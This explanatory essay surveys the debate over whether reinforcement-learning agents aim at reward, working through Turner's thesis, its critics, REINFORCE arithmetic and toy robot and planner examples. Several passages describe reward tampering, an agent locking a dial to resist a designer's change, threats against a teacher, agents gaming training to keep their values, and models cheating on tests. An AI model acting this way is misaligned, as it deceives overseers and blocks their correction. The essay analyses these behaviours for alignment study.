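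With this repair, vonnik's definition is sensible, and it makes sense of much ordinary talk about RL agents. But it can no longer be used to predict what any particular trained policy aims at. Knowing that hearts are for pumping does not tell a doctor whether a patient's heart is pumping, let alone that the heart has pumping as a goal. Vamplew and colleagues make a related point about animals while arguing for multiple rewards. They write that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, but an animal pursues food, water, sex and company, and need not have reproduction stored anywhere as a goal.

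Two robots from the same production line are trained on the same counter. One collects cans and has never touched the test button. The other presses the button all day, and goes to the light switch instead when someone moves the reward there. The repaired definition applies equally to both robots, because both have the function of getting reward. Turner's first thesis, that trained networks will not primarily value their reward signal, is about the difference between them, so someone can accept both the definition and the thesis.

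Going back to the literal reading does not restore the prediction either. If only systems that pursue reward count as RL agents, then all RL agents pursue reward, but one has to find out whether a robot pursues reward before calling it an RL agent. Knowing that an engineer trained it with a standard RL algorithm is not enough to show that it does. The argument seems to yield a prediction only if "RL agent" changes meaning partway through, from "whatever came out of RL training" when one picks out the robot to "whatever pursues reward" when one draws the conclusion.

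The same problem arises for De Font Reaulx, whose slides propose that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which minds represent as what they are to optimise. He lists "Is this still RL?" among the objections, but answering that question would not show whether minds work this way.

### The counter within reach

vonnik's reason for setting tampering aside, that standard agents have no action for it, is correct for an agent in a simulated maze with four moves, since no series of moves will take it into the code that computes the reward.

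The can-collecting robot's actions, by contrast, are commands to its motors. The designer never listed "bin a can" or "press the test button" among them, and both are movements of the same arm. To make it impossible for the robot to press the button, the designer would have to move the button or shorten the arm.

Ring and Orseau built this possibility into their model. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world. The learning agent does not know beforehand that its actions divide this way, so it does not start out treating tampering as a special kind of action. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and Ring and Orseau argue that the RL agent will program the box to send a constant reward of 1.

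They also work out how sure the agent has to be that the box exists. Let P be its probability for this, and r̄ the average reward it can expect without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The first exceeds the second once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If a press of the button counts as a reward of 1, the can-collecting robot averages 0.02 per step by binning a can every five steps. An ideal RL agent in the robot's place would turn to the button by the time it was 50.5 per cent sure that the button worked. An agent that already averaged 0.9 per step might wait until it was 91 per cent sure.

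Hutter was less certain about AIXI. He answered "likely no" to the question of whether it would hack its reward system, which he likened to taking drugs. His reason was that it would die and lose its future reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. He did expect AIXI to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, which a robot could do with only a loudspeaker.

These are ideal agents, and vonnik was talking about ordinary ones. However, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* credits Amodei and colleagues (2016) with the argument that corrupt reward is likely to be a problem for much more limited systems. One of its examples is a boat-racing agent that gets a high reward by going round in circles and loses the race. That agent did not alter the scoring, and in vonnik's terms it had a poor reward function. But it used its normal steering to collect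 reward that didn't mean what the designers intended, as a robot does when it uses its normal arm to press a test button.

vonnik's two claims also pull against each other. If an RL agent by definition optimises the number it receives, then an agent that discovers the button should press it, and tampering is squarely part of the subject. To keep tampering out, vonnik has to mean by "reward" the formula that the programmer wrote down. The robot's designer wrote down 1 for each can. The rule that actually determines the signal also includes 10 for each press, so it is not true of this robot that we know its reward function because we wrote it.

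## The view that reward is a training signal and not the agent's aim

Turner argues from what reward does during training. In a policy gradient method, the reward determines the direction and size of each change to the network's parameters, and it has no further role after that. Whether the resulting network pursues reward is a separate question about the network.

The first thesis of *Reward is not the optimization target* is that trained networks will not primarily value their reward signal. Turner still expects generally intelligent RL agents to care about reward as a secondary, weaker value, so a robot that would go a little out of its way for reward would not refute the thesis.

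His second thesis is that reward is not a kind of utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is relative to the others. Turner thinks reward is more like a schedule for strengthening some of the computations inside a network, because in many set-ups reward shapes those computations during training. In a footnote, he calls reward shaping the most prominent counterexample to the view that rewards express ultimate preferences. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. The designer of the can-collecting robot might add 0.1 for each step towards a can, without believing that ten steps are as good as a can in the bin.

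Shaping shows that a reward function need not express what its designer values, although the original reward of 1 per can does so fairly well. Turner first concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all", which goes too far if it covers the training target. In a later version of the essay, he says instead that reward does not automatically describe what the trained AI values, which is much easier to defend.

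Turner's test for a reward optimizer is whether a system reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In December 2025 he made the test stricter in a public prediction. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, after ordinary RL training and with no instruction to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. The 2022 definition does not require an attempt to influence the signal, so a robot that only walked to whichever room had a working counter could meet that definition but fail the 2025 test.

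Turner also complicates his pizza example in a footnote. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, but says he does not know how pleasure relates to reward in the brain. If the two are closely related, most people seek reward when it comes to pizza, and they avoid counting as reward optimizers in general only because of the word "reliably".

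### The REINFORCE update

The formula that Turner showed vonnik is the update rule of REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. Suppose first that the agent takes one action and the episode ends. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, and r(a) for the reward that follows. The expected return is

J = Σ π(a) r(a)

To raise J, we need to know how it changes when the network's parameters change slightly. This is the gradient, ∇J. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

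∇J = Σ ∇π(a) r(a)

The sum covers every possible action, including those whose rewards the agent has never seen. A standard trick turns it into something the agent can estimate from experience. The gradient of log π(a) is ∇π(a) divided by π(a), so we can replace ∇π(a) with π(a) ∇log π(a):

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. The agent can therefore act many times, work out r(a) ∇log π(a) each time, and take the mean.

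In a longer episode, the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions, τ, is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out, because the network's parameters have no effect on them, which leaves

∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Each factor has a separate role:

- ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action at time t more likely in the state where the agent took it.
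- R(τ) is the return of the episode, which sets the size of the move. A negative return reverses it.
- E is the average over the episodes that the current policy produces.

Reward appears on the right-hand side of the equation only as a multiplier. Turner is right that the network does not have to receive reward as an input, predict it or represent it in any way. But the left-hand side is the gradient of expected return, so vonnik could correctly reply that the average update moves towards more reward. Both points are about the training target, and the equation has no term for what the trained policy steers towards.

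### Five hundred tries

Now reduce the robot's work to a single choice that it makes again and again. It can bin a can for a reward of 1 or press the test button for a reward of 10. The policy consists of two numbers, a preference for each action, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. (It raises e to the power of each preference and divides by the total.) If the preference for cans is 6.9 higher than the preference for the button, the robot presses the button about once in 1,000 tries. Its expected return per try is

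0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.009

With a softmax policy, the gradient for an action's preference is the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the expected return. For the button this is 0.001 × (10 − 1.009), or about 0.009. It is positive, so slightly increasing the preference for the button would raise the expected return. For cans the gradient is about −0.009.

But the robot only has samples. Ignoring the step size, which scales every update, a try that ends with a can in the bin lowers the preference for the button by 0.001, and a press raises it by 9.99. A typical 1,000 tries include 999 small decreases and one large increase, so the average change is 0.009 per try, which matches the expected update.

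If the robot makes 500 tries with its policy held fixed before the algorithm applies the average update, the chance that it never presses the button is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. So in about six batches out of ten, the update makes binning cans more likely and pressing the button less likely, although the opposite change would raise the expected return.

The effect can compound if the policy changes after every try, because each can binned makes a press slightly less likely. With a step size of 1, the chance that the robot gets through 10,000 tries without a press is about 22 per cent. With a fixed policy, it would be about 1 in 22,000. A press on the first try would cut the probability of binning a can to about two in a million. Two robots with the same reward function and the same starting policy can therefore end up with opposite habits. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects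 on RL dynamics* uses a different toy model and refers to "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it first explores.

This result depends partly on the algorithm. Many algorithms first subtract the average reward from each reward. A batch containing only cans would then produce no update, and the robot would go on pressing once in 1,000 tries until a press was rewarded. More exploration would also change the result. If the robot started by pressing once in 100 tries, fewer than 1 per cent of batches would contain no press. Even in the version where each can makes a press less likely, the chance of never pressing falls to zero as the number of tries grows without limit, and some convergence theorems give broadly similar results.

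With enough exploration, then, the agent learns to press the button. To prevent an early accidental press, Turner suggests keeping the button away from the AI until it can model what pressing would do, which concedes that an early press would matter. The arithmetic supports his narrower point that a high reward the agent never receives does not shape its policy, but it doesn't show what either robot aims at.

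### From a rewarded action to an aim

Turner's account of how aims form is based on credit assignment, the part of learning that works out which earlier decisions led to a reward. His example is a robot that puts away trash. While it does so, its network is processing the trash, the bin and the movements of its arm, so the reward strengthens these computations. Later the robot may learn that a button triggers the updates. Turner asks why it would want to press the button, since nothing in its training has strengthened a desire for updates. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the AI might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, but he would call that seeking power rather than reward.

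Turner accepts, however, that a robot will become reward-seeking over time if it already bins cans because it expects a reward, since credit assignment will strengthen that expectation's influence on its behaviour. Much depends on whether the agent already has such thoughts. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments that sufficiently capable agents will think about reward anyway, as a means to other things. He thought it plausible that they would then come to want it for itself.

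The commenter Wei Dai proposed a way that training could lead an agent to pursue reward. A curious agent that receives its reward as one of its inputs would notice this number and find that its behaviour affected it. It might then consider whether to try to increase the number. Even if it decided not to, a slight change towards "yes" would raise expected reward, so training should push it that way. Pope replied that the algorithm "is not that clever", because an agent that never tries "yes" produces no gradient in that direction. Oliver Sourbut agreed that updates cannot reinforce an action the agent has never tried, except as a side effect of generalising from other actions.

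Matthew "Vaniver" Gray thought the side effect was enough. If some of the network's weights already determine how much it cares about reward, and caring about reward helps to produce rewarded actions, then every success strengthens those weights. Turner's best reply was that the network may learn simpler habits first. For example, when the robot already bins cans 999 times in 1,000, binning another raises its preference for cans by only 0.001, which leaves little reinforcement for a more roundabout motive. Gray accepted this reason but pointed out that it depends on the training, and that someone could design a sequence of tasks that encouraged caring about reward.

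*Physics of RL* (2026) explores that possibility with a toy model, comparing reasoning aimed at reward with behaviour that earns high reward without any thought of it. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very improbable and still dominate after training, provided that the training is diverse enough. This is because working out what brings reward could help with every task, while a habit of grasping cans helps only with cans. Turner had mentioned a similar possibility in 2022, using mazes and sonnets as example tasks, though he noted that broad training also selects for doing the tasks themselves. The model depends on its assumptions and gives little indication of how diverse training would have to be for a real system. But it does show that whether simple habits come first depends on the particular training run.

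### Evolution's record

A common objection to Turner is that training selects for policies that collect reward, so it should eventually produce policies whose goal is reward. He replies that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, so the same argument would wrongly imply that people try to maximise it. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Vladimir Mikulik observes in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that if people cared directly about passing on their genes, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs.

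This works as a counterexample because the objection relied on a general rule that selecting for something produces agents that optimise for it, and humans are an exception. Turner explicitly claims no more than this. He says the argument from selection would be too weak on its own even if RL did turn out to produce reward optimisers.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own measure, and that if intelligent species often developed goals that ruined their fitness, there should be traces of some that died out. But success by that measure doesn't show that people aim at fitness, since they can leave a great many descendants while mostly wanting food, company and status. Turner needs only the claim that people regularly trade fitness off against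 other values, which *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* treats as hopefully uncontroversial and clearly separates from the stronger claims it defends about AI.

The analogy is much weaker as a forecast. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) lists the premises of the usual argument, including that people develop AI in a way similar to how evolution developed humans. It describes the argument's flaws as irreparable, although it partly agrees with the conclusion. For Turner's purposes, an obvious difference is that a language model has read about reward before its RL training starts, whereas no human had the concept of genetic fitness until very recently, so selection had no thoughts about fitness to favour.

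A second comparison with humans often gets confused with the first. Brains also learn from reward within a lifetime, and most people do not live for that reward alone. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought this was weak evidence about AI because brains do much besides seek reward. He gave as examples people's fear of death and their desire for their children's success, which learning from reward does not seem to explain well. If he is right, human motives are weak evidence about a system whose motives come mostly from RL.

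### Whatever comes along with reward

Turner has a more direct answer to the argument from selection. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then selecting for getting reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The can-collecting robot may have learned to pursue the counter's signal, cans in the bin, or the clank of metal that follows. If these always occur together in training, each aim yields the same return of 20 per shift, so reward does not push the updates toward one aim over another.

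Mikulik uses a maze to show how an agent's aim could differ from what its training rewarded. An agent learns to find the exit door, which is always red. Its trainers then freeze the policy and put the agent in new mazes, where the exits are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the exits, or it might break down and walk into walls. It might also ignore the exits and go competently to the red objects. In that case, it would be natural to say that it aimed to reach red things, although its training rewarded it for reaching doors.

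Mikulik also argues that reward cannot be the policy's objective, because training uses it only between actions and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This does not seem to follow. People save for pensions that they will not receive for decades. A policy could likewise have an internal model of reward and choose actions that the model predicted would increase reward, even if it never received reward as an input. Mikulik's argument does show that the policy must rely on some representation of reward, which may be wrong.

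The argument about correlates is good but limited. If training cannot distinguish seeking cans from seeking reward, it doesn't favour seeking cans either. To predict that trained agents will not primarily value reward, Turner needs a reason to expect the other aims to form first or more easily, so his prediction depends heavily on his account of credit assignment.

The argument also requires the correlation to be exact. Suppose the robot's counter also sends a 1 for balls of paper. A robot that pursued reward would collect paper as well and outscore one that pursued only cans. Christiano called a perfect match between reward and task "an extremely strong condition". He argued that reward-seeking policies will therefore outperform the rest, and this argument is the main support for a different view. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, answered that a slightly higher score does not always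 decide which policy training produces. For instance, regularisation penalises some networks relative to others during training, and could favour a policy that earns a little less reward.

Turner adds that an intelligent agent with an established aim would protect it. A robot that wants cans in the bin has a reason to stay away from the button if it understands that pressing it will turn it into a robot that presses buttons. He thinks this is why people usually avoid wireheading. Daniel Filan doubted this. He argued that training in a complicated environment should strengthen the habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would tend to lead agents to whatever gives the most reward. Turner thought that experience would refine the habit, and wrote that he is curious about maths and art but not about a life of crime. This comparison assumes that an agent can recognise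 dangerous experiments before trying them.

### What Turner took back

In 2022, Turner wrote that he had started with model-free methods but that the key lessons applied more generally. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients. The limit matters because an agent that plans ahead with a model of its rewards can choose the button without having pressed it before. The narrower claim is also disputed. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

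The more important change came in December 2025, when Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early in RL to become an agent's main aim, and that the agent would not yet know about reward at that point. He said that he had been thinking of robots and had not understood how language models work. Before RL begins, a language model is trained to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and it learns the concepts of reward and reward-seeking AI from that text. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the first RL update, and RL can strengthen them.

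He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, and gives two reasons besides the withdrawn argument. Models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs always pursue reward, and may act accordingly once they regard themselves as smart AIs. It would also probably be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce a reward optimiser without such encouragement.

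This concession is larger than it may appear. When someone asked in 2022 why an early agent would not think about reward, Turner replied by asking why it would not think about the blue walls of its room. That was a fair answer for a robot with random weights, but it fails for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about AIs that want reward and very little about AIs that want blue walls. It remains formally true that the update does not by itself make reward the agent's aim. But for language models, the first thesis now depends much more on evidence about what training produces.

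### Earlier versions of the idea

Eric Drexler separated reward from an agent's aim before Turner did. A section of his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that RL systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. In a passage that a commenter quoted under Turner's essay, Drexler wrote that rewards serve "as signals that guide training" and not as sources of value to the agents. He also noted that developers decide which algorithms and agents to keep, and that they consider qualities such as novelty and promise as well as reward.

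In the same year, Evan Hubinger, Mikulik and their co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They distinguished the base objective, which training uses to select a system, from the mesa-objective, which the system itself pursues if it pursues anything. *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik's informal introduction to that work, has the slogan that being optimised for something differs from optimising for it. For example, a bottle cap can be well optimised for its purpose without pursuing anything. In July 2021, Byrnes remarked that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if RL agents planned to maximise future reward.

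Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, told Turner that his basic point was already in their paper. Turner replied that the paper still called reward an "objective", and he thought it was not one. Van Merwijk then asked what the difference was between calling the reward function an objective and denying that it is one, if either way it affects a model only by reinforcing its computations. There seems to be no difference in the mechanics of training. Turner later reread Mikulik's essay and was pleasantly surprised by it.

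Turner still went further than Mikulik, who argued that a policy's aim may differ from its reward and expected them to differ by default. Turner predicted that trained agents probably won't strongly optimise any reward signal, including one that differs from the signal their designers chose. His later concession weakens this stronger prediction.

### Whether anyone made the mistake

Several readers objected that Turner was correcting an error that few people had made. Ngo thought that even among mainstream RL researchers, few had made it. He recommended distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's, and predicted that RL researchers would give broadly sensible answers to questions put in those terms. When Turner cited *Reward is Enough* as proof that the field was confused, Ngo defended the paper, and Turner conceded that he had misread part of it. Hubinger similarly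 believed that most alignment researchers already understood Turner's point.

Filan defended the sentences that Turner had collected from the RL literature. He said that when a survey describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises reinforcement, it is describing a division of labour in which designers choose a reward function that encourages good behaviour and the agent maximises it. If the algorithm failed to maximise reward, the designers would look for another. Filan's reading of the survey is at least as natural as Turner's. In a second quotation, from a paper on animal learning, Filan took "reward" to mean the things an animal values, such as food and mating. Saying that animals pursue reward is hardly a mistake on that definition, but Turner was not convinced that the paper used the word that way.

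Turner's strongest evidence that researchers mistake reward for the agent's aim comes from individual cases. He said that he was still explaining the point every week, and that a senior researcher had recently made the mistake when asked to predict the result of a training scenario, and had acknowledged it. He also said that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, showed a slide at an alignment workshop that presented RL agents as reward maximisers, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A commenter suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, because Bengio was describing what training searches for and Turner was describing what the policy aims for. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about trained policies in situations unlike their training, though he added that Bengio later seemed to back down.

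These are one participant's recollections, but the written record partly supports them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* had described existing RL agents as having only the goal of maximising expected reward, so some people working on AI risk did make the mistake in print about real systems. The case against RL researchers as a whole is weaker, since much of what Turner quoted from them makes good sense as a description of the training target.

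## The view that it depends on the algorithm and on what the agent knows

Turner's 2023 note on the scope of his essay followed an exchange with Gwern, who had asked in what sense a program that searches through future moves does not optimise reward. Turner replied that such algorithms do optimise it. Gwern thought this conceded nearly all the interesting cases, because he regards people and large language models as planners. He said the essay's argument then applied only to a "narrow (and largely obsolete)" class of agents.

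Other critics also wanted a conditional answer. Byrnes would have softened Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily try". Turner had acknowledged in *Reward is not the optimization target* that some RL algorithm might train agents that optimise reward. The dispute is therefore about which agents do so and how common they are.

### How a planner finds a button it has never pressed

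A model-based agent has a model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. Planning with it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent runs the model on each action available in its present state.
2. It runs the model again from each predicted state, which builds up sequences of actions.
3. It adds up the predicted rewards along each sequence, usually with an estimate of the return from the point where the sequence stops.
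4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, corrects the model if the result was a surprise, and plans again.

In REINFORCE, reward only scales the updates. Here, predicted reward also selects the action.

Suppose the can-collecting robot plans five steps ahead, which is long enough to find and bin one can, for a predicted total reward of 1. If its model predicts a reward of 10 for each press of the test button, pressing five times has a predicted total of 50, so the robot presses the button at the first opportunity. It might have learned about the reward of 10 by watching a technician test the counter, without ever having pressed the button itself and been reinforced for it.

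A second robot plans in the same way, but its model has learned only from shifts spent binning cans. The model predicts a reward of 0 for each press of the button, so five presses have a predicted total of 0, and the robot collects cans. The two robots have the same reward function and planning algorithm, but they behave differently because only the first knows about the button.

If the technician has since disconnected the button, the first robot presses it, receives nothing, corrects its model and goes back to the cans. A robot with a trained habit of pressing might need many failures before it stopped. Gwern points out that researchers use this difference to detect model-based learning in animals and algorithms, because a model-based learner can change course after a single reward or by following a sign. But the correction requires a model that is still learning. If engineers froze the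 model along with everything else, the robot would keep pressing the dead button, because a planner pursues the reward its model predicts.

Planning does not guarantee that the agent will find the reward, either. One commenter imagined that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, had already learned chess and was then rewarded only for sending its king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns. A policy trained to win would guide which moves the program tried, so the program might never try this one and never discover the reward.

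### Search and habit in the same program

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches through possible moves using a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Turner denies that this system as a whole optimises reward. He would call a model-based agent "reward-driven" if it was effective and most of its optimisation came from the search, and he notes that AlphaZero still played extremely well without any search. Gwern answers that the network is only a cache for the search, which corrects the network's mistakes as it goes deeper. He points out that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

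A planner's behaviour can depend on how far ahead it searches. Suppose the designer moves the test button to the end of a corridor, so that the robot needs six steps to reach it and a seventh to press it. The robot's model predicts a reward of 10 for pressing it. But the robot learned its estimates of later return while collecting cans, and these are 5 for an aisle full of cans and 1 anywhere in the corridor.

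A search three steps deep finds no reward in either direction, so the robot relies on its estimates and heads for the aisle. A search seven steps deep finds the press, for a total of 10 + 1 = 11, compared with 1 + 5 = 6 for binning a can and staying in the aisle, so the robot walks down the corridor. If engineers then train the estimates on the results of the deeper search, the estimate for the corridor rises, and eventually the robot will choose it even with a shallow search. Turner's description fits the robot with the shallow search and old estimates, and Gwern's fits it after the deeper search.

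Neither description can be tested on AlphaZero's ordinary games, because reward and winning always coincide in them. An engineer could separate the two by changing the simulator to give a reward of 1 for a loss and 0 for a win. The program would immediately start choosing to lose wherever its search reached the end of the game. Elsewhere, the network's old estimates would keep favouring wins until it had trained on the new scores. Gwern's argument that enough search corrects for the network's errors also requires an accurate model. A Go program can have one, since the rules are fixed, but a robot in an office has to learn its model and will get some of it wrong.

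Turner later insisted that his lesson applied beyond the model-free case, although his analysis was confined to it. This is defensible for planners that rely mostly on learned estimates, because past reward shaped those estimates and they may be high for something that merely accompanied reward. His lesson does not apply to a planner that searches directly for the largest predicted reward.

### Reward received and the present reward function

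Even a planner that searches for reward need not have any reason to alter its reward function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that use cause and effect in machine learning, describes an agent that pushes diamonds and rocks to a goal area. It earns reward for diamonds and loses reward for rocks, but it can also reach a tile that changes the reward function. The survey writes the reward at time t as

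Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where S is the state and Θ (theta) stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. A planner looking ahead could score a future in either of two ways:

Received reward: Σ R(Sₖ; Θₖ)

Present reward function: Σ R(Sₖ; Θ_now)

The first sum uses whatever settings will be in force at each future step k. The second applies today's settings throughout.

Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot removes the test button but leaves a dial that sets the reward per can. The dial is set to 1, and the robot could turn it to 100 in five steps. Binning a can also takes five steps, so the robot would bin 19 cans in a shift instead of 20. A planner that scores futures by the reward it would receive turns the dial, because 19 × 100 = 1,900 is more than 20. If the planner instead scores futures with its present reward function, it compares 19 with 20 and leaves the dial alone.

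Both planners would still press the test button if the designer put it back and their models predicted the reward of 10, because the present reward function includes that reward. Evaluating plans by the present function removes the gain from changing the function, but it does not fix a function that already rewards the wrong thing.

It can also give the robot a reason to resist a legitimate change. Suppose the designer plans to switch the counter from cans to paper halfway through the shift, and the robot could spend five steps locking the dial to prevent this. If it locked the dial, it would bin 19 cans. Otherwise it would bin 10 cans and then 10 balls of paper, which are worth nothing by its present function. A planner that foresees its own later behaviour would therefore lock the dial, since it values the outcomes at 19 and 10. A planner that scores by received reward has no reason to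 lock this dial, since it would earn 20 by leaving it unlocked.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering would serve its objective. They separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The robot would be tampering with the inputs if it left the dial alone but held a magnet to the counter so that it registered a can at every step. A present function that reads only the counter would score this plan highly. Everitt and colleagues describe design principles for each problem and report that combining them can stop both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals. According to *Causal Machine Learning*, the solutions work by removing causal links that would give the agent an incentive to take control.

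The distinction also clarifies some discussions of reward. In 2025, one commenter on Turner's work used an AI wanting to "get reward" to mean that it would do whatever made the untampered reward function give a higher value. Such an AI would exploit a bad test of its work but would have no interest in overwriting its score. It would not be a reward optimiser under Turner's stricter 2025 test, which requires an attempt to influence the reward signal.

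### People and language models

One commenter objected to Gwern's claim that people optimise reward, saying they would not abandon their family to spend life in an Experience Machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes. Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine and human decision-making, defended a version of Gwern's view, arguing that people do optimise for reward but do it badly. He thinks the thought of a suffering family is so vivid that it outweighs a very large number of pleasant experiences, which the person adds up only roughly. On this account, more rational people would pursue reward more strictly. Another commenter doubted that this tendency was more than weak, since many highly capable people choose the things they hold dear over their own pleasure.

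A simpler explanation is that people judge the machine by what they care about now. Someone can predict correctly that they would feel wonderful inside it and still reject it, much as the planner with a present reward function leaves the dial alone. Byrnes thinks the brain works roughly like a model-based RL program, with one part that learns to predict the world and others that learn values through TD errors. In such a design, the learned values guide the agent's choices, and they can differ from the reward that trained them. The fact that people plan is therefore only weak evidence that they plan for reward.

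Gwern extends the claim to language models. He expects a model such as Anthropic's Claude to have learned planning by imitating the people whose text it was trained on, and to optimise reward if it is clever and well informed enough. But the people in those texts mostly plan things like holidays and careers, so imitating them would teach a model how to pursue an aim, but seldom the aim of raising a training signal. Gwern also grants that a model-based algorithm may learn something that does not optimise reward, and that a model-free one may learn something that does. Knowing that a trained network is model-based is therefore not enough to tell what it aims at, and one has to ask what its training selects.

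### When seeking reward pays during training

Christiano argued that training selects for reward-seeking. In his view, once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to improve its results, should then favour the first policy over time.

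The argument requires training situations in which seeking reward yields a higher return than doing the task. In a simple selection process, two dispositions compete for control of the robot, and each one's share grows in proportion to its average return. One is to bin cans, and the other is to work out what the counter will reward and do that. In an office with only cans, both get the same return, so the ratio of their shares stays the same.

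With the counter that also gives a reward of 1 for a ball of paper, suppose that in one shift out of ten, ten such balls lie next to the cans and take no extra time to collect. The reward-seeking disposition gets 30 in those shifts and 20 in the rest, an average of 21. This is only 5 per cent more than the disposition that collects only cans, but the advantage compounds. If the reward-seeking disposition starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, it draws level after about 142 rounds.

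Working out what pays may take time, though. If it costs the robot one can per shift, the reward-seeking disposition averages 20 again and has no advantage. In general, it gains on the other when

f × g > c

where f is the fraction of shifts in which reward and task come apart, g is the extra reward available in those shifts, and c is the cost per shift of working out where the reward is.

A robot with a simple habit of binning both cans and paper would also average 21, without having to work anything out. A reward-seeking robot would do better only if the exceptions kept changing, such as paper one day and cups the next, so that each appeared too rarely for a habit to form. It would also have to be able to tell, before acting, which items would raise the counter. Christiano is right that designers rarely make reward match the task perfectly, but a few stable mismatches would favour a policy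 that had learned those mismatches at least as much as one that sought reward in general.

Turner also objected that a higher score explains why training *should* produce a policy, but not how it does so. Christiano had compared the case to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. He argued that if training could not find useful thoughts that were absent at the start, it would be surprising that GPT-3 learned to process the meanings of words. Turner replied that predicting text gives a network exact feedback on the right output, which RL does not. He added that an agent learning a maze has to distinguish exits from walls to move correctly, but need not represent the place in a computer where its reward is stored. This is convincing if reaching the exit is always rewarded. If what is rewarded varies from one maze to the next, information about reward helps the agent choose its moves.

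### The blueberry in the maze

Turner also relied on his argument that an intelligent agent will protect its aims. He imagined an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to go after blueberries. Because it likes raspberries, it never enters the maze, and so never has the experience that would change it.

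One commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can surely predict the reward. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a model-based program descended from MuZero, would take the blueberry. Another thought Turner's agent was possible because its learned values would guide its choices, even if its model predicted the reward of 100. The two were describing different planners. An agent that evaluates the maze by the reward it will receive goes in because 100 is more than 1, while one that evaluates it by a learned preference for raspberries may stay outside.

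A third commenter cited *Risks from Learned Optimization* for the idea that an agent that cares about raspberries might deliberately take the blueberry, because earning high reward makes training less likely to change what it cares about. This would work only if the training update strengthened the whole line of thought, "get the blueberry for the sake of future raspberries", and not just a taste for blueberries.

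If it did work, an observer could not tell this agent from a reward-seeking one during training. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a model meant to predict an AI's motivations from the behaviour that training selects. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive. Once there are no more updates to guard against, the agent that loves raspberries can ignore blueberries, whereas a reward-seeking agent will go wherever it still expects reward. The follow-up describes the selection model as quite predictive in the short to medium term, but says that it omits how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motives.

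A commenter on Turner's 2025 essay suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 are an intermediate case. The commenter thought these models want to "solve the task" in some weak sense, where "the task" is closer to what training rewarded than to what the user intended, but doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. Such a model might cheat on a programmer's tests without caring about the score those tests produced.

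### Researchers as the ones who maximise

One forum reply attributes the maximising to capabilities researchers. They design RL methods, compare their scores and build on the ones that do well, so reward is a target for them even if it isn't one for any trained policy. The reply predicted that this selection of methods would affect the policies too. Dreamer is a model-based method that trains a policy inside a learned model of the world, and its designers worked hard to get high returns. The reply therefore expected a policy trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze to look more like a reward maximiser than one from researchers who only needed a policy to study.

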